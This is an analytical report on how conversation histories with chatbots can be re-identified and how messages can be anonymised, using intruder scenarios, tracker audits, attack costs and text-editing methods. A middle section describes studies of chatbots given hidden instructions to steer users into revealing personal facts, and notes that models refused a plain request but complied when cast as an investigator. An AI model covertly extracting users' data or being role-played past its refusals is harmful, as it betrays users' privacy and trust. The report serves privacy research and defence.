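*Building disclosure scenarios* (2020), a guide from the UK Anonymisation Network (UKAN), builds on a scheme that Elliot and Dale published in 1999. Suppose the nurse's former partner wants proof of her illness for a custody dispute. An analyst using the scheme would record this as his motive, then ask about his means (his skills and the other data he holds), his opportunity (how he would get hold of her chatbot history) and his target (the diagnosis). The analyst would also check whether he could reach his goal more easily another way, such as asking her mother.

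The next step is to estimate how likely he is to try, how likely he is to succeed, and what would follow in either case. The overall risk is

chance of disclosure = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Measures such as θ, the probability that a unique match is correct, give only the chance that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it. An office that publishes a file because it believes nobody would bother to attack it is relying instead on a low chance of an attempt.

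Some disclosures happen through spontaneous recognition, when someone recognises a person in the data without trying to identify anyone. In UKAN's example, someone working with a file comes across the record of a 16-year-old widower with a baby in their own area and thinks of a neighbour. The 2011 census counted seven widowers of that age in the United Kingdom, so the guess could be wrong, but the baby and the area make the match much more plausible. Spontaneous recognition is most likely in small files whose readers know the people in them, such as staff surveys.

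The result also depends on response knowledge, which means knowing that a particular person is in the data, and on data divergence. Divergence covers the errors, gaps and outdated facts that make records disagree with each other or with reality. In one study, Elliot and Dale estimated that it removed up to two-thirds of correct unique matches. User histories also diverge from reality. The nurse's son, for example, will not be in P1 next year, and some of her questions may be about a friend. UKAN nevertheless advises against relying on divergence for protection, because some records contain no errors and analysts are getting better at inexact matching.

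To avoid underestimating the risk, Hundepool and colleagues assume that the intruder has a register that names everyone in the population, contains every key variable and agrees perfectly with the published file. They also assume that the intruder knows nothing else. Together, these assumptions usually overstate the risk for a survey file, but they can understate it for a conversation, because a friend may recognise a remark about something that no register contains.

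### One history and six intruders

A hypothetical release shows how much the choice of intruder matters. A chatbot has 100,000 users in and around Glasgow. Its provider picks 10,000 of them at random and publishes their conversation histories after deleting names and account details. The nurse's history mentions night shifts on a kidney ward, a son in P1, a half-marathon in October and monthly blood tests, but never her illness. Fifty of the 100,000 users are nurses with a child in P1, and five of those are in the published file.

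Researchers who work with health data often use three scenarios called prosecutor, journalist and marketer, though the names have little to do with the professions. *Utility-driven assessment of anonymized data via clustering* defines the prosecutor as an intruder who knows that the target is in the data. *The Costs of Anonymization*, a case study of clinical data, gives each record a risk of 1 ÷ u, where u is the number of records with the same values for the key variables. If the prosecutor knows only the nurse's job and her son's school year, her risk is 1 in 5. The prosecutor risk of the whole file is the highest risk of any record, so one unique history raises it to 100%.

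A journalist does not know whether the target is in the data. The nurse's history could then belong to any of 50 users, so the risk falls to 1 in 50. *De-identifying a public use microdata file*, which describes a release of Canadian hospital records, assumes this kind of intruder because the file is a random sample.

A marketer tries to name as many people as possible and has no particular target, so the measure is the average risk over all records. The risks within each group of matching records add up to 1, so the average is the number of groups divided by the number of records. If the 10,000 histories contain 800 combinations of job and children's school years, the average is 8%, or 800 correct names. That figure assumes the marketer has a list of the people in the file. With a list of all 100,000 users instead, the marketer would get about 80 names right.

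The nosy neighbour knows the target personally. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes this intruder as a neighbour, coworker, relative or former spouse who knows some of a patient's treatment but not whether the patient is in the file. Hundepool and colleagues also allow for a neighbour who knows the patient is in the file. This difference doesn't matter in the Glasgow example, because the neighbour also knows the nurse's ward and that she ran the half-marathon, and no other nurse in the city fits both facts.

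A neighbour of this kind can have legitimate access to the data. The Government Analysis Function's official UK guidance, *Statistical Disclosure Control for microdata produced from social survey data* (2026), discusses a survey that asked about 120,000 15-year-olds about smoking, drinking and drugs. Its advisers considered a parent who obtains the file legitimately and then looks for their own child by month of birth, religion and household. A parent with access to their teenager's chatbot account would not need to search, because they would already know whose conversations they were reading.

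The motivated intruder starts with no personal knowledge but is determined to find someone. Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, tells organisations to assume that this intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and will question people who might know more. The intruder might be an investigative journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner. The guidance has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025, and the current version lists generative AI chatbots among the intruder's likely sources. In the nurse's case, the intruder could compare the named results of the half-marathon with a hospital web page about staff who ran it for charity.

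Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe the maximum-knowledge intruder, who holds the complete original and published data. This intruder learns nothing new about anyone and only wants to embarrass the office that published the data by showing which published record came from which original. The scenario is used to test how thoroughly a protection method has mixed up a file. It treats any such method as reshuffling values among records and adding a little noise. This works for a table of incomes but not for free text, which has no columns of values to reshuffle.

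| Intruder | What they know | Result for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | Her job, her son's school year and that she is in the file | 1 in 5 |
| Journalist | Her job, her son's school year and that she uses the chatbot | 1 in 50 |
| Marketer | The same facts about all 100,000 users | 1 in 50, and about 80 correct names in the whole file |
| Nosy neighbour | Also her ward and the half-marathon | Identifies her |
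| Motivated intruder | Nothing at first, but can search and ask | Probably identifies her |
| Maximum-knowledge intruder | The original and published files | Matches her history at once but learns nothing |

The Government Analysis Function notes that offices using k-anonymity usually set k at three or five. The nurse's history meets either threshold if the intruder knows only her job and her son's school year, since five histories share those details, but it fails if the intruder also knows about the ward and the half-marathon. A history has no fixed list of key variables, so the result depends mostly on what the intruder knows.

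### Testing a release by attacking it

Statistical offices sometimes check a scenario by playing the intruder. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* gives a legal reason for doing so. A theoretical risk assessment is often not enough to convince a court that the office should withhold data requested under freedom of information law.

Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer divide an intruder test into four stages. The testers first gather information about particular people, usually online. Next they make it comparable with the published file, for example by deciding which of the file's codes fits a job title from social media. Then they attack, looking for evidence for and against each possible match. Finally, someone verifies the matches, ideally a person or organisation that did not make them.

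A language model can help with the first three stages, though verification requires records that link each history to its author. Google had those records for its search data, but the researchers who attacked Anthropic's interview transcripts did not.

Because intruder tests take so much work, Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer recommend them only for new kinds of data, where standard risk measures are hard to calibrate. Published chatbot histories fit that description well, since standard measures require choosing a short list of key variables in advance.

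### The provider can be the intruder

In all these scenarios, the organisation that holds the data also protects it. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer questioned that assumption in 2018, before chatbots became popular. They argued that so many companies were collecting personal data that it was no longer reasonable to assume people trusted all of them to keep it confidential. One remedy they discuss is for people to protect their data themselves before handing it over.

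UKAN's scheme can describe a chatbot's provider, but the provider is an extreme case on most of the scheme's criteria. It may want to personalise replies, improve its product or sell advertising. Its means include a language model that can make the inferences, and every message gives it an opportunity to do so. It also has complete response knowledge, because each conversation history belongs to an account.

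The provider can therefore link every history to its account, so the risk of identity disclosure is 100% for everyone. That makes it useless as a measure, because the nurse scores the same as someone who has only ever asked for recipes. An evaluator has to measure how much better than the baseline the provider could guess each user's attributes, as Templ and colleagues' RAPID does for published files.

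The ICO's guidance similarly does not treat an educated guess about who a record belongs to as a disclosure of personal data, even if the guess is right. But an inference about someone already identified can be personal data even if it is wrong, as in the ICO's example of someone inferring from the price of a house that its owner earns about £100,000 a year. By that reasoning, a stranger's one-in-five guess about which history is the nurse's would not be a disclosure of personal data. But if the provider's model inferred from her blood tests that she has arthritis, that would be personal data about her, whether or not she has it.

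The ICO also considers who holds the data, since the same text can be anonymous to a researcher and personal to the company that holds the account details. A provider can therefore show that its published file is safe without showing that its own use of the originals is safe. An employee of the provider who happens to know the nurse would have both the neighbour's knowledge and access to everything she has written.

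### Tracking companies receive the text with the name

In the audit by Bekos and colleagues, tracking companies' scripts automatically collected conversation titles on 21 of the 42 chatbots, so the chance of an attempted attack no longer matters. An advertising company can receive a title such as "Rescheduling monthly blood tests" without anyone taking an interest in the nurse.

Identifying the user is often just as easy. On 15 of the 21 chatbots, a single company received both the conversation and the user's email address. On eight of those, they arrived in the same request or shared an identifier such as a cookie. On the other seven, the company would have to link them by less certain means, such as the user's IP address. AI Lawyer, a chatbot for legal questions, sent Meta and ByteDance the conversation's title and the email address together.

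Bekos and colleagues also recorded which actions triggered the leaks on nine general-purpose chatbots. On all nine, opening an earlier conversation sent its title to trackers, so users could disclose an old question again by rereading the answer. On six, submitting a prompt also triggered a leak. One script read the text of the prompt from the page before the chatbot had produced a title.

The researchers ran the audit over two weeks in May 2026 from a single location in the United States, using free accounts on websites and accepting all tracking. Users who refuse tracking or live elsewhere may send less data. ChatGPT and Grok removed the relevant trackers during the study, and TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers reported it. The audit shows what the companies received, but not whether any of them read the titles or inferred anything from them.

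A statistical office chooses what recipients get and can make them sign a licence first. A tracker receives the words as the user writes them, before any protection. Even if the provider later publishes a carefully anonymised file, the tracker still has its unprotected copy.

### Chatbots that steer the conversation

A survey interviewer asks questions the office has approved, whereas a chatbot can choose each question to find out something the user does not intend to reveal. Staab and colleagues simulated this by giving GPT-4 a public task, to be an engaging conversation partner, and a hidden one, to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex. In every round, the model summarised what it had learned and used the summary to plan its next message. Other copies of GPT-4 played 20 invented users and were instructed not to reveal any of the three facts.

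Over 224 conversations, the steering model guessed location correctly 60% of the time, age 50% and sex 68%. The location result is the most striking, since random guessing would be right about half the time for sex. But the users were simulated, and real people may be harder to lead because they might become suspicious of repeated questions about topics like the weather.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested the idea on 502 people. They randomly assigned each participant to one of 12 chatbots, which paired each of three open models with each of four styles. The benign style had no special instructions. The direct style asked for personal information at every turn, and the user-benefit style answered the user's request before asking. The reciprocal style also offered sympathy, stories about other people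 and assurances of confidentiality. Participants learned the study's full purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

All three malicious chatbot styles obtained significantly more personal facts than the benign one. More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something, compared with 24% of those who received an optional form promising a more personalised chat. That comparison probably overstates the chatbots' advantage, because skipping a form is easier than ignoring a question mid-conversation.

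The direct and user-benefit chatbots obtained the most facts, but participants found them riskier and lied to them more. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to a benign one. An intruder who needs true answers might well prefer the reciprocal chatbots, because participants trusted them about as much as the benign ones, although they obtained fewer facts than the direct and user-benefit chatbots.

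Building these chatbots took little skill. The models refused a plain request to collect personal information but complied when the researchers gave them the role of an investigator or detective. The models needed no further training, and several online platforms let anyone publish a chatbot with such instructions.

The nearest equivalent in official statistics is an intruder who sends a database a series of queries, adapting each to the previous answer. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe a defence in which the database refuses any query that, combined with earlier ones, would isolate too few people. In a conversation, the user has to judge when to refuse. The nurse would have to notice that answering a friendly question about her ward, after earlier ones about her son and her running, would leave only one person who fits.

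### What an attempt costs

According to the Government Analysis Function, statistical offices have long considered a file safe enough if identifying someone would take a disproportionate amount of time, effort and expertise. Twenty years ago, they assumed the intruder was a government analyst working for a few hours with ordinary office software. Under the current guidance, they should consider specialists with specialist tools, internet access and far more computing power.

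Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer cite an intruder test in which gathering information on 100 people took about three person-months. At 160 hours a month and an assumed $30 an hour, that is 4.8 hours and $144 per person. Lermen and colleagues report that their agent correctly named two-thirds of the Hacker News users they tested, taking minutes and costing $1 to $4 per profile. They attribute the new danger mainly to this fall in cost, since a skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues.

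| Targets | At the pace of the older test | At $1 to $4 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 4.8 hours, $144 | $1 to $4 |
| 100 people | 3 months, $14,400 | $100 to $400 |
| 1,250 people, as in Anthropic's interviews | 3 years, $180,000 | $1,250 to $5,000 |

The comparison is rough because the older testers started with named people and collected facts to look for in a file, whereas the agent started with a text and looked for the name. The price per profile also excludes building the agent and checking its answers. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, the agent would still be several times cheaper than the person in all but the most expensive cases.

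A lower price makes attacks worthwhile even when they usually fail. An intruder who cares only about money will try if

chance of success × value of a correct name > cost of an attempt.

If an attempt succeeds 2% of the time, a $144 search pays off only when a correct name is worth more than $7,200. Few people's chat histories are worth that much to a stranger. The threshold falls to $200 for a $4 search and $50 for a $1 search, amounts that a blackmailer or fraudster could expect to exceed quite often. The ICO also lists curiosity as a motive, which may be enough to prompt a search that costs only $1 or $4.

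The high cost of an attack is therefore a poor reason to publish a file of conversations. Under UK law, identifiability depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology, and the ICO says that organisations should give a method more weight as it becomes cheaper. The ICO also warns that a public file is almost impossible to retract, so the provider would have to argue that an attack will remain too expensive for as long as copies exist.

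A provider can still defend a release with evidence that attacks fail, and this defence does not depend on the intruder's budget. D'Entremont and colleagues, for example, identified only about one target in 1,000 in Google's anonymised search data. Cheaper attacks also make such evidence easier to collect. If testers attack 100 histories and identify nobody, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate about one such test in 20 would identify nobody. With 1,000 histories, the limit falls to 0.3%, and running the agent would cost no more than about $4,000. The limit applies only to the type of intruder tested, so tests with an agent that searches the web cannot show what the nurse's colleagues would recognise.

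### Which scenarios carry over

An analyst can apply the prosecutor, journalist, marketer, nosy neighbour and motivated intruder scenarios to published conversations by changing what each intruder knows and can afford. The key variables should include any detail in the conversation history, and the outside sources should include the open web and whatever a language model retains from its training. The analyst should assume that an attempt costs a few dollars and that a difference in wording between two sources gives little protection. For people with little about them online, the neighbour probably deserves the most attention, because a web search finds few of the facts that friends and relatives already know. The maximum-knowledge intruder is harder to adapt, because someone would first have to define what it means to reshuffle free text.

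The provider, the tracking company and the steering chatbot have no real counterpart in official statistics, where intruder scenarios begin with a file that a trusted office has protected and released. The provider already holds the original conversation with the user's name attached, the tracking company receives parts of it before anyone can protect them, and the steering chatbot helps write it. Changing the published file cannot stop any of them, so protection has to apply earlier, to what users send, what the provider may infer or pass on, and what the chatbot may ask.

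## Removing and generalising details in text

A user who wants to keep a fact from a chatbot's provider has to change the message before sending it. Statistical offices use suppression (deleting values) and generalisation (broadening them) to make data less revealing without making them false. Both methods are easy to apply to a sentence, but an office editing a table can also count how many people share the remaining values, which lets it promise a minimum level of protection.

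### Three edits to a table

Suppose a statistical office plans to release nine invented health records from Glasgow and the nearby town of Paisley. It has deleted the names and now has to make the key variables less revealing:

| Original key variables | Released key variables | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 34, nurse, Glasgow | 30–39, health worker, Glasgow area | Arthritis |
| 36, midwife, Paisley | 30–39, health worker, Glasgow area | Asthma |
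| 38, nurse, Glasgow | 30–39, health worker, Glasgow area | Depression |
| 52, bus driver, Glasgow | 50–59, driver, Glasgow area | Diabetes |
| 55, taxi driver, Paisley | 50–59, driver, Glasgow area | Diabetes |
| 58, lorry driver, Glasgow | 50–59, driver, Glasgow area | Diabetes |
| 78, vicar, Glasgow | Over 75, job deleted, Glasgow area | Angina |
| 83, beekeeper, Paisley | Over 75, job deleted, Glasgow area | Heart failure |
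| 97, novelist, Glasgow | Over 75, job deleted, Glasgow area | Irregular heartbeat |

The office has generalised most values, turning ages into ten-year bands, jobs into broader occupations and towns into one area. It has top-coded the three highest ages, meaning it replaced every age above a threshold with a single open category. IHSN explains that the highest ages and salaries are usually rare and therefore identifying. The office has also suppressed the jobs of the three oldest people, because no useful category covers a vicar, a beekeeper and a novelist.

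A statistical office can generalise a variable throughout a file or only where a value is rare. CBS's *Statistical Disclosure Control*, a glossary from the Dutch statistical office, describes the first approach, global recoding, as collapsing several categories into one. LMU Open Science Center's *Non-Perturbative Techniques* illustrates the second, local recoding, with a file that has few Asian participants, where "China", "India" and "Nepal" become "Asia" and all other countries stay unchanged. Local recoding loses less information but is harder to document consistently. Editing a message resembles local recoding because the editor decides phrase by phrase how broad to be.

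### k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness

The released file is k-anonymous for k = 3, because at least three records share each combination of key variables. Someone who knows that a 34-year-old Glasgow nurse took part will find three records that fit her and has a one in three chance of picking the right one.

*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) mentions the best-known weakness of k-anonymity, the group attribute disclosure already seen in the village clinic's table. In this file, all three drivers have diabetes. A later condition, l-diversity, requires every group to have at least l different confidential values. The drivers' group has only one, so it fails even for l = 2.

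The three oldest people have three different diagnoses, so their group satisfies l-diversity for l = 3, yet all of them have heart disease. A further condition, t-closeness, requires the distribution of confidential values in each group to be within t of the distribution in the whole file. If the office treats the heart conditions as one value, 100% of the oldest group has it, compared with 33% of the file. The difference is 0.67, so the group does not satisfy t-closeness for t = 0.5.

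Each refinement removes information. Under t-closeness with t = 0, age and job would reveal nothing about illness, so researchers could not learn from the file that heart disease is more common in old age. Like Dalenius's definition, t-closeness treats such a link as disclosure.

### Why a single message has no group

All three conditions describe a file of records. Grötzner and Tippe concede in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* that nobody can guarantee k-anonymity for messages to chatbots, because there is no list of everyone a message might fit.

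Even if a provider had thousands of requests for help with a text to a manager, like the Glasgow nurse's, it could make three of them identical only by cutting each down to what they share, perhaps "I need to swap a shift". The assistant could not then soften the tone of any of the texts, because it would not have seen the full text.

A message also has no fixed list of key variables, so an editor who does not know what "P1" means will leave it in. Even a phrase that contains no personal fact can single out a text. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, give the example of a court ruling that still contains the words "battery and robbery" after someone has masked the personal details. If only one ruling in the court's collection contains that phrase, anyone who can search the collection can find the original.

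Lison and Anderson could apply a threshold of k to text because they had the whole collection, 13,759 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. A program listed the phrases of up to seven words that appeared in only one ruling, and a language model reworded them until it had removed as many as it could. Across 252 test rulings, this broke about 99.8% of the links between phrases and their source, compared with 40% when the same model rewrote the text without a list. When the program checked phrases only one at a time, 43% of the links survived if an intruder could search for up to three phrases together.

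The threshold protects only against phrase searches. An intruder who compares meanings could still match a rewritten ruling to its source. Lison and Anderson argue that preventing this would distort the text too much for it to serve its purpose. Their method could be used by a provider on conversation histories it already holds, but not by a user editing one message.

### Deleted details that the remaining words reveal

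sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, the European handbook's chapter on tables of sums, shows how a reader can recover a deleted figure. An industry with three branches produced goods worth 56,600 million euros. The office publishes this total and the figures for two branches, 47,600 and 8,002, but suppresses the third. A reader only has to subtract:

56,600 − 47,600 − 8,002 = 998.

The remedy is secondary suppression, deleting a harmless figure to protect a sensitive one. If the office also deletes the 8,002, readers learn only that the two missing figures add up to 9,000. The office could withhold the total instead, but then readers would not know how much the whole industry produced.

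Deleting a detail from text doesn't protect it if readers can infer it from what remains. Staab and colleagues imagine someone who writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. If an anonymiser deletes only the current age, anyone who knows when the person wrote the comment can work it out, because the iPhone came out in 2007. A conventional test would score the anonymiser at about 50% for finding one of the two revealing passages, even though it has not protected the person's age.

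Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, measured how often a program can recover masked details. They used 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had marked names, places, dates and similar details for masking. For each gap, the program searched a collection of background documents for relevant extracts, and a small language model guessed the missing words from those extracts and the surrounding text. The program inserted each guess before moving on to the next gap, so a correct guess could help with later ones.

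With general background documents, the best version recovered 15% of the masked passages exactly. It recovered 16% of key variables but only 7% of direct identifiers such as names. When the background collection included the original rulings, the overall rate rose to 57%.

The 15% figure is probably too high for private messages. The general documents included summaries of the same cases, some written by a language model for the experiment, and nobody publishes summaries of a nurse's chats. On the other hand, the guessing model had only four billion parameters, and a leading model would have far more knowledge of its own.

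Statistical offices use software to choose secondary suppressions, which works because they know every sum that connects the cells of a table. Nobody can list all the ways one part of a message implies another, so the only way to check whether a detail masked in text can be inferred is to have a capable reader or a language model try to recover it.

### One message through redaction and rewriting

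A typical redaction tool looks for names, places, dates and numbers. A rewriting model can replace any revealing phrase with a broader one. The following invented edits show what each might do to the nurse's message, leaving out her opening request to make it sound less grumpy:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I'm on nights on the ward all week, my P1 is off for the September weekend and my mum can't take him, so I need to swap Friday. And I can't move my bloods again, the clinic wants them every month. |
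| After redaction | I'm on nights on the ward all week, my P1 is off for the DATE weekend and my mum can't take him, so I need to swap DATE. And I can't move my bloods again, the clinic wants them DATE. |
| After one round of rewriting | I'm on nights all week, my son is off for a long weekend and my mum can't take him, so I need to swap Friday. And I can't move my regular appointment again. |
| After two rounds | I'm working all week, my child is off school and my family can't help, so I need to swap Friday. And I can't move my appointment again. |

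With the invented figures used earlier for Glasgow parents, hiding "September" lowers the probability that she lives in the Glasgow area from 73% to 25%. But the redacted version still mentions the ward and the blood tests, and it no longer gives the day she needs to swap, which her manager has to know.

The rewritten versions use a method that Staab and colleagues call adversarial anonymisation. One model plays the intruder, guessing the writer's attributes and explaining each guess. A second model edits the passages that led to those guesses, and the first then guesses again from the new version. The cycle ends when the first model can no longer infer anything or after a fixed number of rounds. In the nurse's case, the first round removes "P1" and "bloods", and the second removes weaker cues such as "mum", which suggests a British writer.

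Staab and colleagues tested adversarial anonymisation on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier study. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure tool had redacted them. The figure was 45.3% after three rounds of adversarial anonymisation with GPT-4 and 41.6% after five.

The utility score runs from 0 to 1 and combines a model's ratings of readability and meaning with a measure of shared wording. The Azure versions scored 0.76, and the rewritten versions still scored higher after five rounds. In a separate test on synthetic texts, 50 people rated the redacted texts 0.38 for readability and 0.47 for preserving meaning, and the rewritten texts 0.89 and 0.73.

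The editor did much better when it could see the guesses. Without them, GPT-4 achieved less privacy and less utility in five rounds than in two rounds with them. An editor apparently needs to see how a text reveals personal attributes before it can make a small and effective change.

Generalisation hid people's cities better than their countries. After three rounds, the attacker's accuracy was 1.3% for cities but 46.1% for countries. This is good protection for someone who fears that a stranger will find them, but it does little for someone who wants to hide their country.

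Some cues are also hard to generalise because they lie in the topic itself. Staab and colleagues describe a comment about lipstick from which the attacker correctly guessed the writer's sex, even after the editor had removed every mention of it. They leave open whether such an attribute counts as anonymised. If the test is whose information the guess draws on, the comment still discloses something about the writer, because the writer chose the topic.

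Staab and colleagues used GPT-4 as both the guesser in the editing cycle and the final attacker, which may make the method look better than it is, although they also examined other attackers. They say their results don't guarantee protection against a stronger attacker or one with more background knowledge. Newer models can both attack and edit better than GPT-4.

If the editor runs on the chatbot provider's servers, the provider still receives the original message. Staab and colleagues therefore included open models that people can run themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B came close to GPT-4, but it needs more powerful hardware than most people own.

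### TRACE and word-level editing

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method meant to make the editor more precise. TRACE keeps the cycle of guessing and editing but also gives the editor a list of words and an explanation of the guess. The list contains the 10 or 30 words with the highest attention weights in a small open model when it is about to guess the attribute. The explanation goes step by step and quotes the words behind each step. For the nurse's home, the list would ideally include "P1" and "September".

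The table shows the share of attributes that OpenAI's GPT-4o guessed correctly:

| Texts | Editing model | Original text | Adversarial anonymisation | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 525 synthetic texts | GPT-3.5 | 71% | 39% | 28% |
| 525 synthetic texts | GPT-4o | 71% | 26% | 27% |
| Synthetic Reddit-style profiles | GPT-3.5 | 71% | 46% | 41% |
| Synthetic Reddit-style profiles | GPT-4o | 71% | 42% | 34% |
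| Real Reddit comments | GPT-4o | 79% | 41% | 30% |

On the 525 synthetic texts, TRACE has a clear advantage with GPT-3.5 as the editor but none with GPT-4o, perhaps because a stronger editor can find the revealing words by itself. TRACE keeps its lead on the other texts. However, every percentage Yan and colleagues report for the real comments is a multiple of 1/70, so that test probably covered only 70 attributes, and TRACE's lead there would be a difference of eight correct guesses.

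It is uncertain how much utility the texts lose in editing. A language model rated the edited texts for meaning, readability and invented content. With GPT-4o as the editor, TRACE scored 87 out of 100 and adversarial anonymisation scored 88. With GPT-3.5, the scores were 81 and 92. Yan and colleagues conclude that a capable editor can protect privacy with almost no extra loss of utility. But the accuracy figures they print beside the scores of 87 and 88 are those their main results give for GPT-3.5, so it is unclear which model edited those texts.

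An intruder may also be satisfied with a short list of possible answers. When Yan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the attacker on text processed with TRACE, its first guess was right for 27% of attributes, but one of its first three guesses was right for 56%.

Results by attribute also need a baseline. TRACE reduced the accuracy of a smaller attacker, Llama 2 13B, from 74% to 7% for location and from 51% to 17% for occupation. For gender, accuracy fell from 79% to 53%. A coin toss would be right about half the time, so TRACE had removed most of the attacker's advantage over guessing, although Yan and colleagues treat this result as a weakness of anonymisation. Income is a more convincing example of that weakness, since accuracy fell only from 51% to 41%.

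One of the paper's examples shows how bland TRACE's output can become. The writer recalls loving Sean Connery's Bond films as a teenager and calls himself "a bloke in Montreal". TRACE changes the films to "famous movies", the gadgets to "different possibilities" and the bloke to "a person in a city". The attacker, which had correctly guessed that the writer was male, now guesses female. This counts as a success, even though the new guess is false and readers can no longer tell that the text was about Bond.

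More recent methods also weigh privacy against utility while editing. *GRASP* (2026) trains one model to rewrite a text, attack it and judge how much of its meaning remains. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) first rewrites a transcript until a guessing model can infer nothing from it. It then produces several versions that restore some of the lost content, limits how many specific details each may contain, and checks each for privacy and utility.

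### A sanitiser that aims for a group of five

Grötzner and Tippe designed a program that sits between an organisation's staff and an outside chatbot. A language model inside it follows written rules based on European data protection law. The model removes sensitive details the request does not need, then replaces or generalises others, and deletes a detail completely only as a last resort. The goal is for at least five people in the world to fit the details that remain.

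The model estimates this number from its general knowledge, so k ≥ 5 is a target here rather than a guarantee. The tests of BRANCH showed that such estimates are rough, so when the model estimates five, the true number could easily be one.

The sanitiser also leaves attributes in the text if they no longer point to an identifiable person. Grötzner and Tippe assume that the provider would have to find the writer through public records. That may hold for a shared company account, but the nurse writes from her own account, so the provider would know whose monthly blood tests they were.

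Grötzner and Tippe tested the program on 127 messages and compared it with Presidio, Microsoft's open redaction tool. The program removed all the personal details that identify someone on their own, while Presidio removed 53%. The program also removed 90% of the trade secrets that only the context reveals, compared with 3% for Presidio. On 27 especially difficult messages, the program neutralised 82% of the personal data. It failed on long requests for career advice, and in one case the human reviewers could not agree whether the description fitted one person or more than five.

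Human reviewers also compared the chatbot's answers to the original messages with its answers to the edited ones. The sanitiser caused a severe loss of usefulness in 18% of cases and a moderate one in 15%, compared with 22% and 20% for Presidio. Presidio caused fewer severe losses than the sanitiser on 25 synthetic messages full of personal and business details (16% against 28%).

In one of those messages, a user asks why they cannot activate a program called PhotoMaster Pro X, which shows the error code ACT_005. The sanitiser changes the program's name to protect confidential business information but leaves the code. Since the code has meaning only for that program, the chatbot can offer only generic advice. Grötzner and Tippe call this the semantic coupling limit and conclude that strong privacy and high utility can be incompatible in technical text.

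The example supports the conclusion only weakly, because many people presumably use the same program and its name would rarely identify anyone. Grötzner and Tippe also describe the edit as an error of prioritisation. They give a better example in a message from someone seeking advice about a niche research topic and a paper that person has published. The paper identifies its author, but advice that ignored the paper would answer a different question. The same conflict arises outside technical work when someone asks whether a painkiller is safe with their arthritis drug, because the answer depends on the drug, which reveals the illness.

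*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes suppressing only the private details that a request does not depend on. This would keep the nurse's Friday and remove her P1, but it would also keep the arthritis drug in the question about painkillers. A user with such a question must either disclose the illness or go without a precise answer.

The sanitiser is also slow, taking 14 seconds per message on average. The small models that Grötzner and Tippe tried on an ordinary graphics card could not do the work, so they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a stand-in for a future local model. Their results show that the rules can work, but a company using the same setup today would be sending its secrets to another provider.

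### Letting an estimate of k guide the edits

In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (August 2026) tested whether estimates of k could be used to improve a local model's edits. The local model rewrites a user's request, sends it to a stronger remote model and adapts the answer for the user. The researchers used an automatic method to improve the local model's instructions, rewarding good answers and high values of k, as estimated by a simplified version of BRANCH. They developed the instructions on 166 real chatbot requests and tested six local models on a separate set.

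Answers improved for five of the six models, but the estimates of k hardly changed for most of them. The share of direct identifiers and similar details that reached the remote model fell for two models, in the best case from 29% to 11%, and rose for the other four. The largest rise was from 35% to 67%. Li and colleagues, who had left these leaks out of the reward, suggest that answer quality drove most of the changes.

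The measure of k may have given the models little to learn from. It is a logarithmic score on which 100 means 400 million people, 50 means 20,000 and 0 means one. If the estimator finds nothing it can use, it returns the full 400 million. Most of the averages were already above 93 before the experiment began.

An average also hides the people at greatest risk. If 95 rewritten requests each fit 400 million people and five each fit only their author, the average score is 95. A k-anonymous file cannot contain such cases, because every record must meet the threshold. A rewriting tool would need to report its lowest scores. Li and colleagues also say that their estimates have not yet been calibrated against real population figures.

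### What people notice and how they rewrite

Where software fails to find the revealing phrase, users may miss it too. In Wang and Feamster's study, 240 participants each read four short synthetic comments, each of which revealed one of eight attributes. They recognised the right attribute 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at more than 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% recognised the revealed attribute in all four comments.

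Wang and Feamster then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given a simple instruction, succeeded with 50% of the comments. Rescriber is a tool built to remove personal information from prompts. Of the comments in which it detected something to change, it succeeded with 24% when it inserted placeholders and 12% when it used broader terms.

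A rewrite hid an attribute only if it changed the words that revealed it. One comment, about how an MBA had opened doors in the writer's career and personal life, revealed the writer's education. Changing "MBA" to "my degree" hid this, but deleting "career-wise" did not. In another case, ChatGPT changed Munich's Residenz to "a famous palace" but kept the ghost of an executed monarch and the ornate halls, and a model could still infer Munich. A participant instead wrote about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, which hid the city.

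To compare strategies, Wang and Feamster examined 124 rewrites, some of which used more than one:

| Strategy | Rewrites using it | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing or replacing words | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting words | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Making the meaning ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The researchers picked these examples to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so the success rates are higher than they would be among all rewrites. The 71% figure also comes from only about 14 rewrites. But the gap between paraphrasing and the other strategies is large, plausibly because a paraphrase keeps the meaning that gave the person away.

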